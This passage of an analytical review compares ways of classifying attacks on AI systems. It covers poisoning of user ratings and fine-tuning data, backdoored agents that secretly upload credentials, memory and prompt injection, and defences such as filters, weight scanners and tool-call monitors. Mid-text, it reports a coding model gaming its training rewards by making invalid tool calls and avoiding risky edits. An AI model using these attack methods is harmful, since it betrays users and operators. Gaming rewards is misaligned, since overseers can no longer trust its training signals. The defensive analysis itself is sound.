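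The random choice helps the attacker because a rating can reinforce only an answer that the model gives. In the simplest form of training on rewards, if the model gives the false answer with probability *p*, the average push towards that answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 when *p* is one half, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1 per cent. An attacker who asked about the animal directly would hardly ever see the false answer, and so could rarely reward it.

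The researchers simulated these ratings and mixed them with ordinary feedback, so that 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the attacker. They then retrained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on this data. When asked to pick the correct statement about the animal, the model picked the false one 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 to 65 per cent of the time afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts.

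In a test with false financial news, the model picked the false headlines 34 per cent of the time before any attack and 73 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. Ordinary feedback did little to dilute the attack, since few other users' ratings would have concerned the same headlines. Clean text similarly did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

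When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two choices, the false facts appeared only with very large amounts of poison, and in 16 per cent of answers when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned. Insecure programming was easier to teach, and 200 poisoned examples produced it in 60 per cent of solutions. When the team used direct preference optimisation for training, the rates for the invented animal were only 11 per cent with two choices and 5 per cent with open questions. These rates are much lower than the main result, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

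The experiments did not test a commercial product, and a provider might filter ratings or limit how much one account can contribute. But ratings do influence commercial models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem, although nobody had attacked the system.

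### Retraining every five hours

Some companies now train on live use almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, updates its Composer model. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science, an online course, dates the account to March 2026.

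Jackson and colleagues report no poisoning, but Composer did exploit flaws in how they calculated rewards during training. At first, the training system discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

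An attacker would have to imitate the reactions that the system rewards, and it is unclear how many accounts that would take when the data runs to billions of tokens. The results for false headlines suggest that the volume of data alone may not protect a model if hardly anyone else gives feedback on the attacker's subject.

This attack happens while one version is in use and the company is collecting data from its users to train the next. It changes the weights and can affect every user of the new version. The company can undo it by going back to an earlier version, but with a release every five hours, a problem noticed after a week could be 33 versions old. Going back that far would also discard what the model had learned from honest users. Retraining without the attacker's feedback would keep more of this, if the company can identify that feedback.

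It is hard to say how common such products are. AI Engineer (2026), in an account of a conference talk, describes a range from one-time training on saved records, through daily updates, to updates after each request. It reports that many companies are still doing one-time training and that others have begun to update models while serving customers. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that saved memories and revised instructions are spreading faster than weight updates because they are cheaper and people can inspect and reverse them.

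### Customers who train their own copy

Companies that keep their models' weights private may still sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a separate version of the model on them, and the customer sends prompts to that version without seeing its weights. Li and colleagues treat this as a distinct kind of access, in which an attacker can only upload data and observe the outputs.

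A customer who fine-tunes a provider's model may be the attacker. Unlike an ordinary poisoner, this customer chooses the whole dataset. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for fine-tuning intended to remove a model's refusals or other built-in safety measures. The resulting model behaves as the customer wanted, so it is the provider who is deceived.

Checking the uploaded examples for harmful content is not enough to prevent this. In their own experiments, Li and colleagues found that harmless examples could weaken the safety training of models that had learned to follow instructions. A customer can therefore damage a model's safeguards by accident, or deliberately by uploading data that looks innocent.

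The attack happens during fine-tuning and changes the weights of one customer's version, while other customers continue to use the original. It puts at risk the people who use the customer's product and the people the customer wants to harm with it. The provider can end the attack by withdrawing that version, which it could not do if the customer had downloaded the weights and trained them on their own hardware.

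A fine-tuning service can also help someone prepare an attack on a model in ordinary use. Andrey Labunets and colleagues reported in 2025 that an attacker could use the training scores such a service returned to customers to write more effective prompt injections against Google's Gemini models. The hostile text reaches the victim's model later, when an application reads it, and that model's weights do not change. Deleting the attacker's fine-tuned version would therefore not stop the attack.

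### Models that train while they answer

Test-time training changes the weights as part of answering. Suppose a vision system trained on clear photographs meets fog. Nobody has labelled the foggy pictures, so the system trains on a task that it can mark without labels, such as working out how far a picture has been rotated. It then classifies the picture with the adjusted weights

*w*<sub>*x*</sub> = *w*<sub>0</sub> − *ηg*(*x*)

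where *w*<sub>0</sub> are the released weights, *η* is the learning rate and *g*(*x*) is the gradient of the error on the rotation task. A language model can do something similar by practising next-token prediction on a document before it answers questions about it.

If the system then returns to *w*<sub>0</sub>, a hostile picture can spoil only its own classification. The attack works like evasion, except that it changes the weights. If the system instead continues from *w*<sub>*x*</sub>, the same picture can affect everyone who uses that running copy afterwards, until the operator reloads the original weights.

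Related systems adjust to a whole batch of inputs, which lets one person's input immediately affect the result for another's. Suppose a classifier subtracts the batch's average score from each picture's score, to cancel the effect of fog, and labels anything above zero a stop sign. Four pictures with scores of 4, 2, −2 and −4 have an average of zero, so the classifier labels the first two as stop signs. If an attacker adds a picture with a score of 16, the average rises to 3.2. The second picture's adjusted score falls to −1.2, and the classifier misses that stop sign even though the attacker did not alter the picture.

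Tong Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that hostile images in a batch could make image classifiers mislabel other, unaltered images. Tianshuo Cong and colleagues attacked systems that carry their adjustments forward, and found that poisoned inputs could reduce accuracy on later ones. These experiments used image classifiers, so they provide little evidence of how a language model would respond.

Some experimental language models store part of their context in the weights of a small internal network and update those weights as they read. In these models, altered context and altered weights overlap.

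### Are these just new training stages?

| Case | Stage of entry | Altered state | Who is affected | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private memory | Use | Stored text | One user | Delete the note and any copies |
| Shared memory | Use | Stored text | Anyone whose request retrieves it | Find and delete the records |
| Users' ratings | Use of one version, which is data collection for the next | Weights | Everyone who uses the next version | Go back to an earlier version or retrain |
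| Fine-tuning service | Fine-tuning | Weights of one customer's version | That customer's users and targets | Withdraw the version |
| Test-time training, changes discarded | Use | Weights, briefly | Whoever sent the input, or shared its batch | Happens automatically |
| Test-time training, changes kept | Use | Weights of the running copy | Later users of that copy | Reload the original weights |

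One response to these cases is to keep the old boundary and say that some training now happens after release. The Berkeley researchers already counted the periodic retraining of a spam filter as training. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) separates "static" poisoning, before deployment, from "live" poisoning of a system that keeps learning. In its hypothetical example, an AI travel agent learns from ratings, and an attacker floods it with five-star reviews for a fraudulent seller. Natanzi and Tang extend this approach to stored text by including a retrieval and memory stage in their list.

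This works well for ratings and fine-tuning services because each has a training run with a beginning and an end, which produces a new version that somebody can test before release. Cursor repeats this cycle every five hours.

Counting every memory rewrite as training works badly, because an agent may read and rewrite its memory in every session. Almost any hostile email that such an agent reads would then be a training attack, and the boundary between training and deployment would no longer separate much. One could limit "training" to changes in the weights, as Li and colleagues do in their survey of fine-tuning. But that would exclude MINJA, which teaches an agent a lasting habit by example, and include test-time training even when the changes are discarded.

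### Is persistence a better boundary?

The alternative is to classify an attack by whether it leaves anything in the system that can affect a later task. MINJA then counts as poisoning, and a hostile picture counts as evasion if the system discards its effects. This test also separates an instruction that an assistant obeys once from the same instruction saved in its memory.

Whether deployment has become training should depend on whether the attack leaves a lasting change in the system, not on the harm it causes. An injected instruction that empties a bank account may leave no trace in the assistant. How long a change lasts is also a matter of degree, since a single conversation can stay open for weeks and a user might delete a saved note the same day.

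Classifying attacks by persistence alone would put a note that one user can delete in a minute in the same category as a backdoor that a developer might have to retrain the model to remove. Something that persists may also be harmless, as Letta's unused memories show, and it may not come from an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) tests whether ordinary conversations can corrupt an assistant's long-term memory when nobody is attacking.

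It is therefore more useful to ask whether the altered state persists than to replace lifecycle stages with persistence. We also need to ask who else uses that state. If the medical agent in Dong and colleagues' experiments had kept a separate memory for each user, the attacker could have poisoned only their own memory, unless they got into someone else's account.

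## Does the stage of an attack tell a defender what to do?

The main practical reason to sort attacks by stage is that different people control each stage. A hospital that uses a chatbot can't inspect the web pages in the model's pretraining data, and the laboratory that trained the model can't delete a false document from the hospital's archive. If the hospital knows where an attack got in, it knows who could have kept it out and roughly how much work it will take to remove. The stage is less useful for deciding where to put a defence, because checks at the point of entry often miss the attack and somebody at another stage may still be able to prevent the harm.

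### Controls and repairs

| Where the attack enters | Who can act there | What they can check | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's developer | Sources, hashes, quality of documents | Retrain from a point before the poison |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever fine-tunes the model | The examples, and behaviour before and after | Go back to the base model and fine-tune again |
| Distribution | The publisher, the sharing site and the person who downloads the file | Signatures, the weights, behaviour of the version that will run | Replace the model or adapter |
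| Use, through an archive | The application's operator | Who wrote or changed each document | Delete the document |
| Use, through saved memory | The operator and sometimes the user | The notes and where they came from | Delete the note and any copies |
| Use, through the context alone | The operator | Inputs and tool calls | End the session |

Retraining is by far the most expensive of these repairs. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to remove the influence of particular training data, mainly as protections for privacy. A developer can retrain the model without the data, either from scratch or from a copy saved partway through training. The developer can also adjust the finished weights, which takes less computing but gives weaker guarantees. Researchers have extracted information that a model had supposedly unlearned.

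Checkpoints help a developer recover from poisoned fine-tuning data much more than from poisoned pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through a pretraining run, the first appears on average after 1/251 of the run (0.4 per cent), so going back to the last clean checkpoint means repeating almost all of it. If the poison is in the fine-tuning data, the developer can keep the base model and repeat only the later steps. In both cases the developer must first work out which data was poisoned, or the retrained model will learn from it again.

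How much work a repair takes depends more on what the attack changed than on when it entered, as with users' ratings and saved memories. Repair also doesn't undo actions the system has already taken, so ending a session won't bring back money that an agent has transferred.

### What a hash can check

Hashes protect a dataset against an attacker who buys one of its listed domains. The publisher hashes each item when compiling the list, and a developer who downloads the items later hashes them again and discards any that don't match.

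The check detects only changes made between those two dates, so a page that was already hostile when the publisher compiled the list will pass. For an archive such as Common Crawl, which distributes the pages themselves, a matching hash shows only that the developer has an exact copy, including any poison. Developers need filters to catch poison that this check misses, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult.

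### Can filters find the poison?

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use to spoil training data. One of them, Poison Fountain, gives web crawlers text and code that look normal but contain deliberate mistakes. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of its code samples. Even so, 93.6 per cent of the samples passed the filters developed for StarCoder2, an open programming model, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code.

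The researchers also tested "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Filters let through only 16.4 per cent of this text, but 91.9 per cent once the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. The filters evidently respond to a document's form rather than its accuracy. The researchers found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published pretraining dataset. That is very little material, and it was meant to waste crawlers' time or lower a model's quality, so it doesn't show that anyone has planted a backdoor this way.

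Filters can catch undisguised attacks. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier marked all of the study's pretraining poisons as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to make them look natural.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the attacker offers fine-tuning data and promises that it will improve a model's test scores. A filter that removed the inputs with the highest perplexity, including up to 5 per cent of the clean ones, caught 2.8 per cent of the poison in a general-knowledge dataset. Discarding examples at random at the same rate would have caught about 5 per cent. The filter failed because the poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones.

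A second filter removed the examples with the highest loss after some training. On two of the three datasets, almost every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so this filter kept the poisoned examples. Removing the lowest-loss examples would have worked, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance whether to remove the high-loss or the low-loss examples.

Filters can work better on data that combines several media, such as images and text. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a filter that found at least 90 per cent of the poison in each of 19 datasets, while three rival filters averaged 46.9, 36.5 and 7.4 per cent. The filter relies on relationships across the dataset, and the result may not carry over to plain web text.

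### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't see its training data, but can examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner that checks models for backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produce a fixed output, without being given the trigger or the output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

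Thirteen clean models is a small sample for testing a tool meant to work at scale. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner may also miss backdoors whose trigger varies or depends on context, such as any discussion of a particular company.

*ToxScreen* tested whether a defender who knows which behaviour to worry about can find the trigger, using roughly 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, but found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. Trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time did find the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. Without that help, a defender looking for a two-token trigger from the same vocabulary would have 576 million ordered pairs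 to try.

Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a test that identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models were small, with fewer than 400 million parameters. The test was weaker against the eight models trained to evade it, where the trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights but not overall.

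These methods are more useful for choosing models to investigate than for declaring a model safe. Tanveer (2026) states this limit for his own scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method suggested phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but they would have shown an investigator where to look next.

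### One attack, several places to defend

Vassilev and colleagues' numbered map of defences separates the stage of a defence from the stage of an attack. For attacks through the prompt, it lists defences in pretraining (phase 2), post-training (phase 3), evaluation (phase 4) and deployment (phase 5). During deployment, the operator can reword inputs, limit the number of queries, ban abusive users, or run a second model that detects and ends harmful conversations. But the second model may fail on the same inputs as the first.

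Vassilev and colleagues also recommend designing the application on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. They give much the same advice for poisoned models and for prompt injection, so an operator can adopt this defence without knowing whether the attacker acted during training or during use.

Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, separately records where each of 15 risks is introduced, where people or systems can encounter it ("exposed"), and where an organisation can reduce it ("mitigated"). A companion page, *Risks*, adds who can act. It distinguishes model creators, who train or develop models, from model consumers, who build products with them.

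| Risk | Introduced | Exposed | Mitigated | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or after the developer collects the data, including in storage and training | Data filtering, training and evaluation, or the finished model's behaviour | Early in development, by cleaning data and controlling access to it | Creators |
| Prompt injection | In the model, which can confuse instructions with data | During use | Filtering inputs and outputs; training and evaluation | Both |
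| Rogue actions | When someone connects agents or plugins | During use | Checking outputs and limiting permissions | Consumers |

Hu and colleagues built a pretraining backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's program. Under the entry for data poisoning, the attacker introduces this risk on the web, before the developer collects any data. Filtering or evaluation may expose it, or it may be exposed only when the agent runs the program. Evaluation right after pretraining could easily miss it, because the attack rarely worked until after fine-tuning.

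Google makes only model creators responsible for mitigating data poisoning, so a company that runs an agent but didn't create its model would find nothing to do under that entry. Under the entry for rogue actions, Google lists poisoning as a possible cause and tells the same company to limit the agent's permissions. The company would find this defence only by looking up the harm (rogue actions) as well as the attack (data poisoning).

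"Introduced" also doesn't always refer to where the attacker gets in. It roughly does for data poisoning, but for prompt injection Google names the underlying weakness in the model, which exists before any attacker writes anything.

In September 2025 Google gave the framework's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group (OASIS Open, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Risk Map* defines seven roles, including model provider and application developer. It links each control to the risks it addresses, the parts of the system where it applies and the people responsible.

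CoSAI groups training with fine-tuning because it considers their risks and safeguards generally the same. The grouping is reasonable for choosing a type of control, since both stages need clean data and restricted access. But it obscures that they differ in the cost of repair, and that people can read a small fine-tuning dataset but not a pretraining corpus.

### Stopping a trained-in backdoor at run time

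A company can block Hu and colleagues' attack without finding the trigger, for example by preventing the agent from running programs downloaded from unknown servers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the limits software enforces on an agent determine how far an undetected prompt injection can spread. The same limits apply when a malicious instruction comes from the model's weights.

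Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. Their backdoored agents behaved normally until the system date reached 2026, then uploaded the user's credentials while doing the requested work, without mentioning the upload in their replies. The monitor used a small classifier to screen every call in about 4 milliseconds. The most suspicious calls went to a language model, which read the conversation and decided whether the user's request justified each one.

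The classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35 per cent of legitimate ones. Adding the language model cut false alarms to 1.73 per cent without missing any malicious calls. At that rate, a company whose agents made 10,000 legitimate calls a day would have about 173 wrongly flagged. Every malicious call in the test was the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the system would catch other attacks.

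Pallakonda and colleagues order their defences by what the defender has access to. Anyone running an agent can monitor its tool calls. Someone with the weights can also run the model with its randomness turned up, which may reveal the hidden tool call without the trigger. A third method compares the model with a clean one trained by the same recipe, which is practical for a model-sharing site but not for an ordinary user. For a company choosing a defence against a backdoor, this ordering is more useful than knowing the stage at which the backdoor entered.

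Permissions can't block an action the agent needs for its job. An accounting agent must be able to make payments, and a backdoor that makes a programming agent write insecure code needs no special permission.

### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection happens during use, but one of the main defences against it takes place during training. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) puts outside text in a separate message type and trains the model to treat anything there as data, even if it looks like an instruction. A company that rents access to a model depends on the provider to do this training. The defence also relies on attackers being unable to get their text out of that message type and pass it off as a trusted message.

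*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this problem to an older one, in which attackers inserted code into memory meant for data and got the computer to run it. Operating systems now mark such memory as data, and the hardware does not run code stored there. Language models have no equivalent barrier, because training them to ignore instructions in data can fail. The paper therefore recommends enforcement outside the model, by labeling data with its source and checking each tool call against rules.

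*Twin Agent* (2026) divides the work between two agents. The Explore Agent reads untrusted tool returns but can't take privileged actions. The Safe Agent can take those actions but sees only trusted text and short hints from the Explore Agent. A detector blocks any hint that seems to contain an injection. The paper calls the design secure, assuming that short injections seldom work against leading models. If attackers learn to write short injections that work, the design will depend on the detector.

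Even perfect separation would not stop some attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt a tool's inputs even when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, if a bill contains a false account number, the Explore Agent could pass the number on as a short, accurate hint, and the Safe Agent would pay the attacker. To catch the false number, the company would have to compare it with the supplier's details on file before paying.

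## Should attacks be sorted first by stage or by input channel?

Most taxonomies of attacks on AI systems record several properties of each attack, but one has to come first in a printed list. Lifecycle stage is the traditional choice. The main alternative is input channel, the route by which the attacker's material reaches the system. Security researchers faced similar choices in the 1990s when classifying software flaws and computer break-ins, and the tests they developed also apply to AI.

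### What a good classification has to do

Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, wanted organisations to be able to combine and compare their records of attacks. They listed six properties that a satisfactory set of categories should have:

- Mutually exclusive: an attack that fits one category fits no other.
- Exhaustive: every possible attack fits somewhere.
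- Unambiguous: the definitions are precise enough to leave no doubt.
- Repeatable: different people classify the same attack in the same way.
- Accepted: the categories make enough intuitive sense for people to adopt them.
- Useful: the result gives some insight into the field.

Howard and Longstaff expected any real taxonomy to fall short on some of these tests. A list of attack names fails the first test, because a virus may contain a logic bomb (code that waits for a set condition before doing damage) and so fit both names. Sorting attacks by result, such as corrupted data, leaked data or denial of service, gives categories that overlap much less. But Howard and Longstaff point out that so few categories provide little information.

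Repeatability matters because people want to count attacks. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) draw a comparison with biology, where two animals of the same species always get the same classification. An equally consistent scheme for security flaws would show which kinds are most common and where to concentrate effort. But they show that two flaws could each be classified in more than one way under all three schemes they review.

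Aslam, Krsul and Spafford (1996), in *Use of A Taxonomy of Security Faults*, tried to prevent such disagreements by using a series of yes-or-no questions to classify faults. For example, a fault is a race condition if an attacker exploits it during a timing window between two operations.

Lifecycle stage was already one of the disputed axes. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) classified 50 flaws by how and when each entered the system and where in the system it was. They found that 38 flaws entered during development, 3 during maintenance and 9 during operation. They acknowledged that maintenance and operation overlap in time, so they separated the two by activity. Maintenance meant controlled changes after release, while operation included unauthorised changes, such as those a virus makes.

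They also warned that some flaws were hard to place. They assigned a flaw to the specification if they could confirm that the programmer had faithfully followed a bad one, and to the source code otherwise. The recorded stage could therefore depend on which documents the researchers had. Aslam and colleagues criticised the scheme for having categories that were too general and no clear criteria for choosing between them.

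### The case for channel

A company can list its input channels before anyone attacks it. An AI office assistant might receive material from its users, incoming email, the public web and a few outside tools. For each channel, the company can work out who can write to it and put a check where its software receives the material.

Natanzi and Tang include a table of attackers that is close to a list of channels. One kind of attacker can only send prompts, and the suggested defences include training the model to refuse and limiting the number of requests. Another controls outside content such as web pages, PDFs and emails, and the defences include labelling text with its source, accepting only approved sources and limiting what the model may do. Both attackers act while the system is in use, so the company could not tell from their stage which set of defences it needs.

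Sorting by channel also suits the people who run a system. In *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997) classified intrusions by technique and result. They took the system owner's viewpoint because they thought it would suit more people than a scheme for developers and vendors. Similarly, the owner of an AI application today can usually see the routes into its own software but not how another company trained the model.

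Material often passes through several channels. If an agent's browsing tool opens a hostile web page, one person might record the channel as the public web and another as a tool return. One way to settle this is to record the last place the material came from before it reached the operator's or developer's own software. The web page then counts as public web, because the browser belongs to the operator. A reply from an outside company's weather service counts as a third-party tool.

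Even with that rule, sorting by channel can attribute an attack to the wrong person. For example, Microsoft found "summarise with AI" buttons whose planted requests arrive as the user's own messages.

### The case for stage

The stage of an attack roughly indicates what the attack has changed, how long the change will last, whom it can affect and who can repair it.

Stage is a less reliable guide to how long an attack's effects last when the attack enters during use, since only some of these attacks change anything that persists. The altered state shows the duration more directly, so someone who sorts by stage to learn the duration is using stage as a substitute for altered state.

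An investigator may also find the altered state easier to establish than the stage or channel. If a downloaded model has a backdoor, tests on the weights might reveal it, but they probably wouldn't show whether the poisoned data came from a web page during pretraining or from a contractor during fine-tuning. Training mixes the attacker's material with everything else, which makes its origin difficult to recover.

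### One web page, and two attacks during use

Suppose an attacker publishes a page with a false claim and a hidden instruction. A crawler copies the page into a pretraining dataset, a company saves a copy in the archive its chatbot searches, an agent opens the live page during a task, and an assistant saves a sentence from the page as a memory. The channel is the public web in all four cases, but the consequences range from a change in a model's weights to text that disappears when the task ends.

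Sorting by stage works slightly better here because it separates the page's one entry during pretraining from its three entries during use. Telling the archive, the live page and the memory apart requires knowing which state the attack altered, or using a finer list of stages that includes components such as retrieval.

A jailbreak and a malicious tool return present the opposite problem. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt to get around the model's restrictions. In a malicious tool return, an outside tool sends an instruction to an agent working for an honest user. Both attacks enter during use, change only the current context, and can take effect immediately. They differ only in channel, and the difference matters because the user is the attacker in the first case and the likely victim in the second.

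### Ten attacks

The table codes ten attacks, with the channel recorded by the rule above.

| Attack | Stage of entry | Channel | Altered state | Stage of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Backdoor in web pages that a crawler collects | Pretraining | Public web | Weights | Use, when the trigger appears |
| 2. False claim on a page that a chatbot finds by searching | Use | Public web | Current context | Use, in the same conversation |
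| 3. Instruction on a page that an agent saves as a memory | Use | Public web | Stored text | Use, in later tasks |
| 4. Swapped labels in preference pairs from a contractor | Fine-tuning | Supplied training data | Weights | Use, when the trigger appears |
| 5. Examples that a customer uploads to remove a model's refusals | Fine-tuning | Supplied training data | Weights | Use, by that customer |
| 6. Adapter with a backdoor | Distribution | Downloaded file | Weights | Use, when the trigger appears |
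| 7. Chat template with a hidden instruction | Distribution | Downloaded file | Stored text | Use, in every conversation |
| 8. Jailbreak | Use | User's message | Current context | Use, at once |
| 9. Instruction in a reply from an outside tool | Use | Third-party tool | Current context | Use, in the same task |
| 10. Memory planted through a pre-filled prompt | Use | User's message | Stored text | Use, in later conversations |

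Ten attacks make 45 possible pairs. A pair is tied if both attacks have the same code, so an axis that leaves fewer ties separates the attacks better.

| Property recorded | Tied pairs |
|---|---|
| Stage of effect | 45 |
| Stage of entry | 12 |
| Altered state | 12 |
| Channel | 6 |
| Stage of entry and altered state | 5 |
| Stage of entry and channel | 4 |
| Channel and altered state | 1 |
| Stage of entry, channel and altered state | 1 |

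Sorting by stage of effect does not separate the ten attacks, because all of them do their harm during use. Sorting by stage of entry leaves 12 pairs of attacks in the same category, and ten of those pairs are among the five attacks that enter during use. Sorting by input channel leaves six such pairs.

The comparison is slightly unfair to stage, because an axis with more categories can separate more attacks. Channel has five categories, so it could leave as few as 5 ties among the ten attacks, and it leaves 6. Stage has four categories, so it could leave as few as 8, and it leaves 12. Altered state has only three categories and leaves the fewest ties that three categories allow. The counts also depend on which attacks are chosen. A list of mostly training-data attacks would favour stage, while a list of mostly attacks on agents would favour channel even more.

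Using Natanzi and Tang's finer list of eight stages would reduce the number of ties from 12 to 5. Attack 8 would move to prompting and attack 9 to tool execution, leaving attacks 2, 3 and 10 together under retrieval and memory. But prompting and tool execution separate these attacks largely by where the text comes from. A finer list of stages therefore works well for attacks during use partly because some of its stages distinguish input channels.

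In this table, stage of entry adds no information once the channel and altered state are known. It would matter for a hostile tool description, which has the same channel and altered state whether it is present at installation or added later.

Attacks 4 and 5 still match on every axis in the table, except for the notes about when the effect appears. Attack 4 deceives the developer, while attack 5 deceives the provider of the fine-tuning service. To separate them, a taxonomy also has to record the attacker's goal or who is deceived.

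### Goal first, stage last

In the March 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative systems first by what the attacker wants to achieve, then by the capability the attack requires. They say one can "further" categorise an attack by learning stage and by the attacker's knowledge and access.

Sorting attacks first by the attacker's goal helps a manager who wants to know, for example, how private data might leak, but the categories overlap more. The index for generative AI lists 13 kinds of attack in 20 places, under four goals and a separate heading for supply-chain attacks. Prompt injection appears under all four goals. The attacker's goal can also be hard to establish, because an investigator may find a planted instruction without knowing what it was for.

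The capability level has four terms:

| Term | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Training data control | Insert or change training examples |
| Query access | Send inputs to the model and see its responses |
| Resource control | Change documents or web pages that the model reads at run time |
| Model control | Change the model's parameters, for example through open weights or a public fine-tuning service |

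Query access is almost purely a channel, but training data control and resource control each combine a channel with a stage. An attacker who can edit a web page has training data control if a crawler collects the page for training, and resource control if a chatbot reads it while answering a question. The attacker does the same thing in both cases and may not know which will happen.

The combined terms are convenient when the stage is already known, because one label gives both the route and the time. They are less suitable for planning, because a company that lists its attackers by capability could enter the same person under two headings without noticing that both capabilities come from one web page. Model control also overlaps with training data control, as in attack 5, where the customer changes the parameters by supplying the training examples.

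Natanzi and Tang's table of attackers similarly can put the same person in two categories. Someone who controls web pages that a system may retrieve is an "external-content adversary", while someone who can influence pretraining data is a "corpus/data adversary". They say these categories aren't mutually exclusive. Villa and colleagues separate the attacker's entry point from the phase, but their two axes nearly coincide.

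Some schemes put neither stage nor channel first. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) divides 50 attacks into those on models and those on the infrastructure around them, then rates the skill each requires. It counts both training data and inputs as parts of the model, so the first division would not separate poisoning from a jailbreak. The skill rating can help a university decide which attacks to prepare for first. But it can quickly go out of date, because an attack that needs an expert today needs much less skill once somebody publishes a tool for it.

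### Do people agree about timing?

There is little evidence about how consistently people assign attacks to stages. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest related exercise, an AI risk database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers coded 1,480 of the risks by who or what causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment.

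| Timing | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | 13% |
| After deployment | 62% |
| Both, or not clearly specified | 25% |

A quarter of the risks therefore had no single place on a timeline with only two stages. These include risks that span both periods, such as heavy energy use, and risks whose original descriptions did not specify a time, such as "resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift". The equivalent share was 20 per cent for cause and 30 per cent for intent, so timing was not unusually difficult to code. The database also covers much more than attacks, including discrimination and job losses, so the share for attacks alone could differ.

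These figures don't show whether two people would choose the same code, because one researcher coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues checked agreement on which papers to include, and two people made the same choice for 21 of 23 articles. The team has not formally tested whether independent users would classify risks the same way, but recommends doing so.

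Such a test would have to allow for lucky agreement. If two people assigned the three timing codes at random, in the proportions in the table, they would agree on about 46 per cent of risks (0.62² + 0.13² + 0.25²). Researchers often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agreed on 70 per cent of the risks, *κ* would be about 0.44, which means they had achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

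Definitions are another source of disagreement. Slattery and colleagues adapted their timing categories from a 2016 taxonomy that did not define "deployment", so they defined it as use of the product by end users rather than only by developers. They acknowledge that the two periods simplify a process in which companies release, monitor, retrain and re-release models.

*Astra* (2026), a framework for assessing AI risks, divides the lifecycle into development, deployment (the operational rollout) and usage (people's interaction with the system). If a problem arose during the rollout, before the public had access, *Astra* would place it in deployment, but the repository's definition would place it before deployment.

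The two schemes also differ in that *Astra* records where in the process a risk originates, while the repository records when the risk is presented as occurring. A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data originates in development but harms people during use. Two careful coders could therefore code it differently even if they agreed on every fact of the attack. Recording the stage of entry and the stage of effect separately would remove this source of disagreement.

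Nobody seems to have run a comparable exercise for channel. Coders might agree more often about the channel of a user's message than about that of a web page that arrived through two tools, but that is a guess. In a fair test, several people would each record both stage and channel for the same incident reports.

### The cost of recording everything

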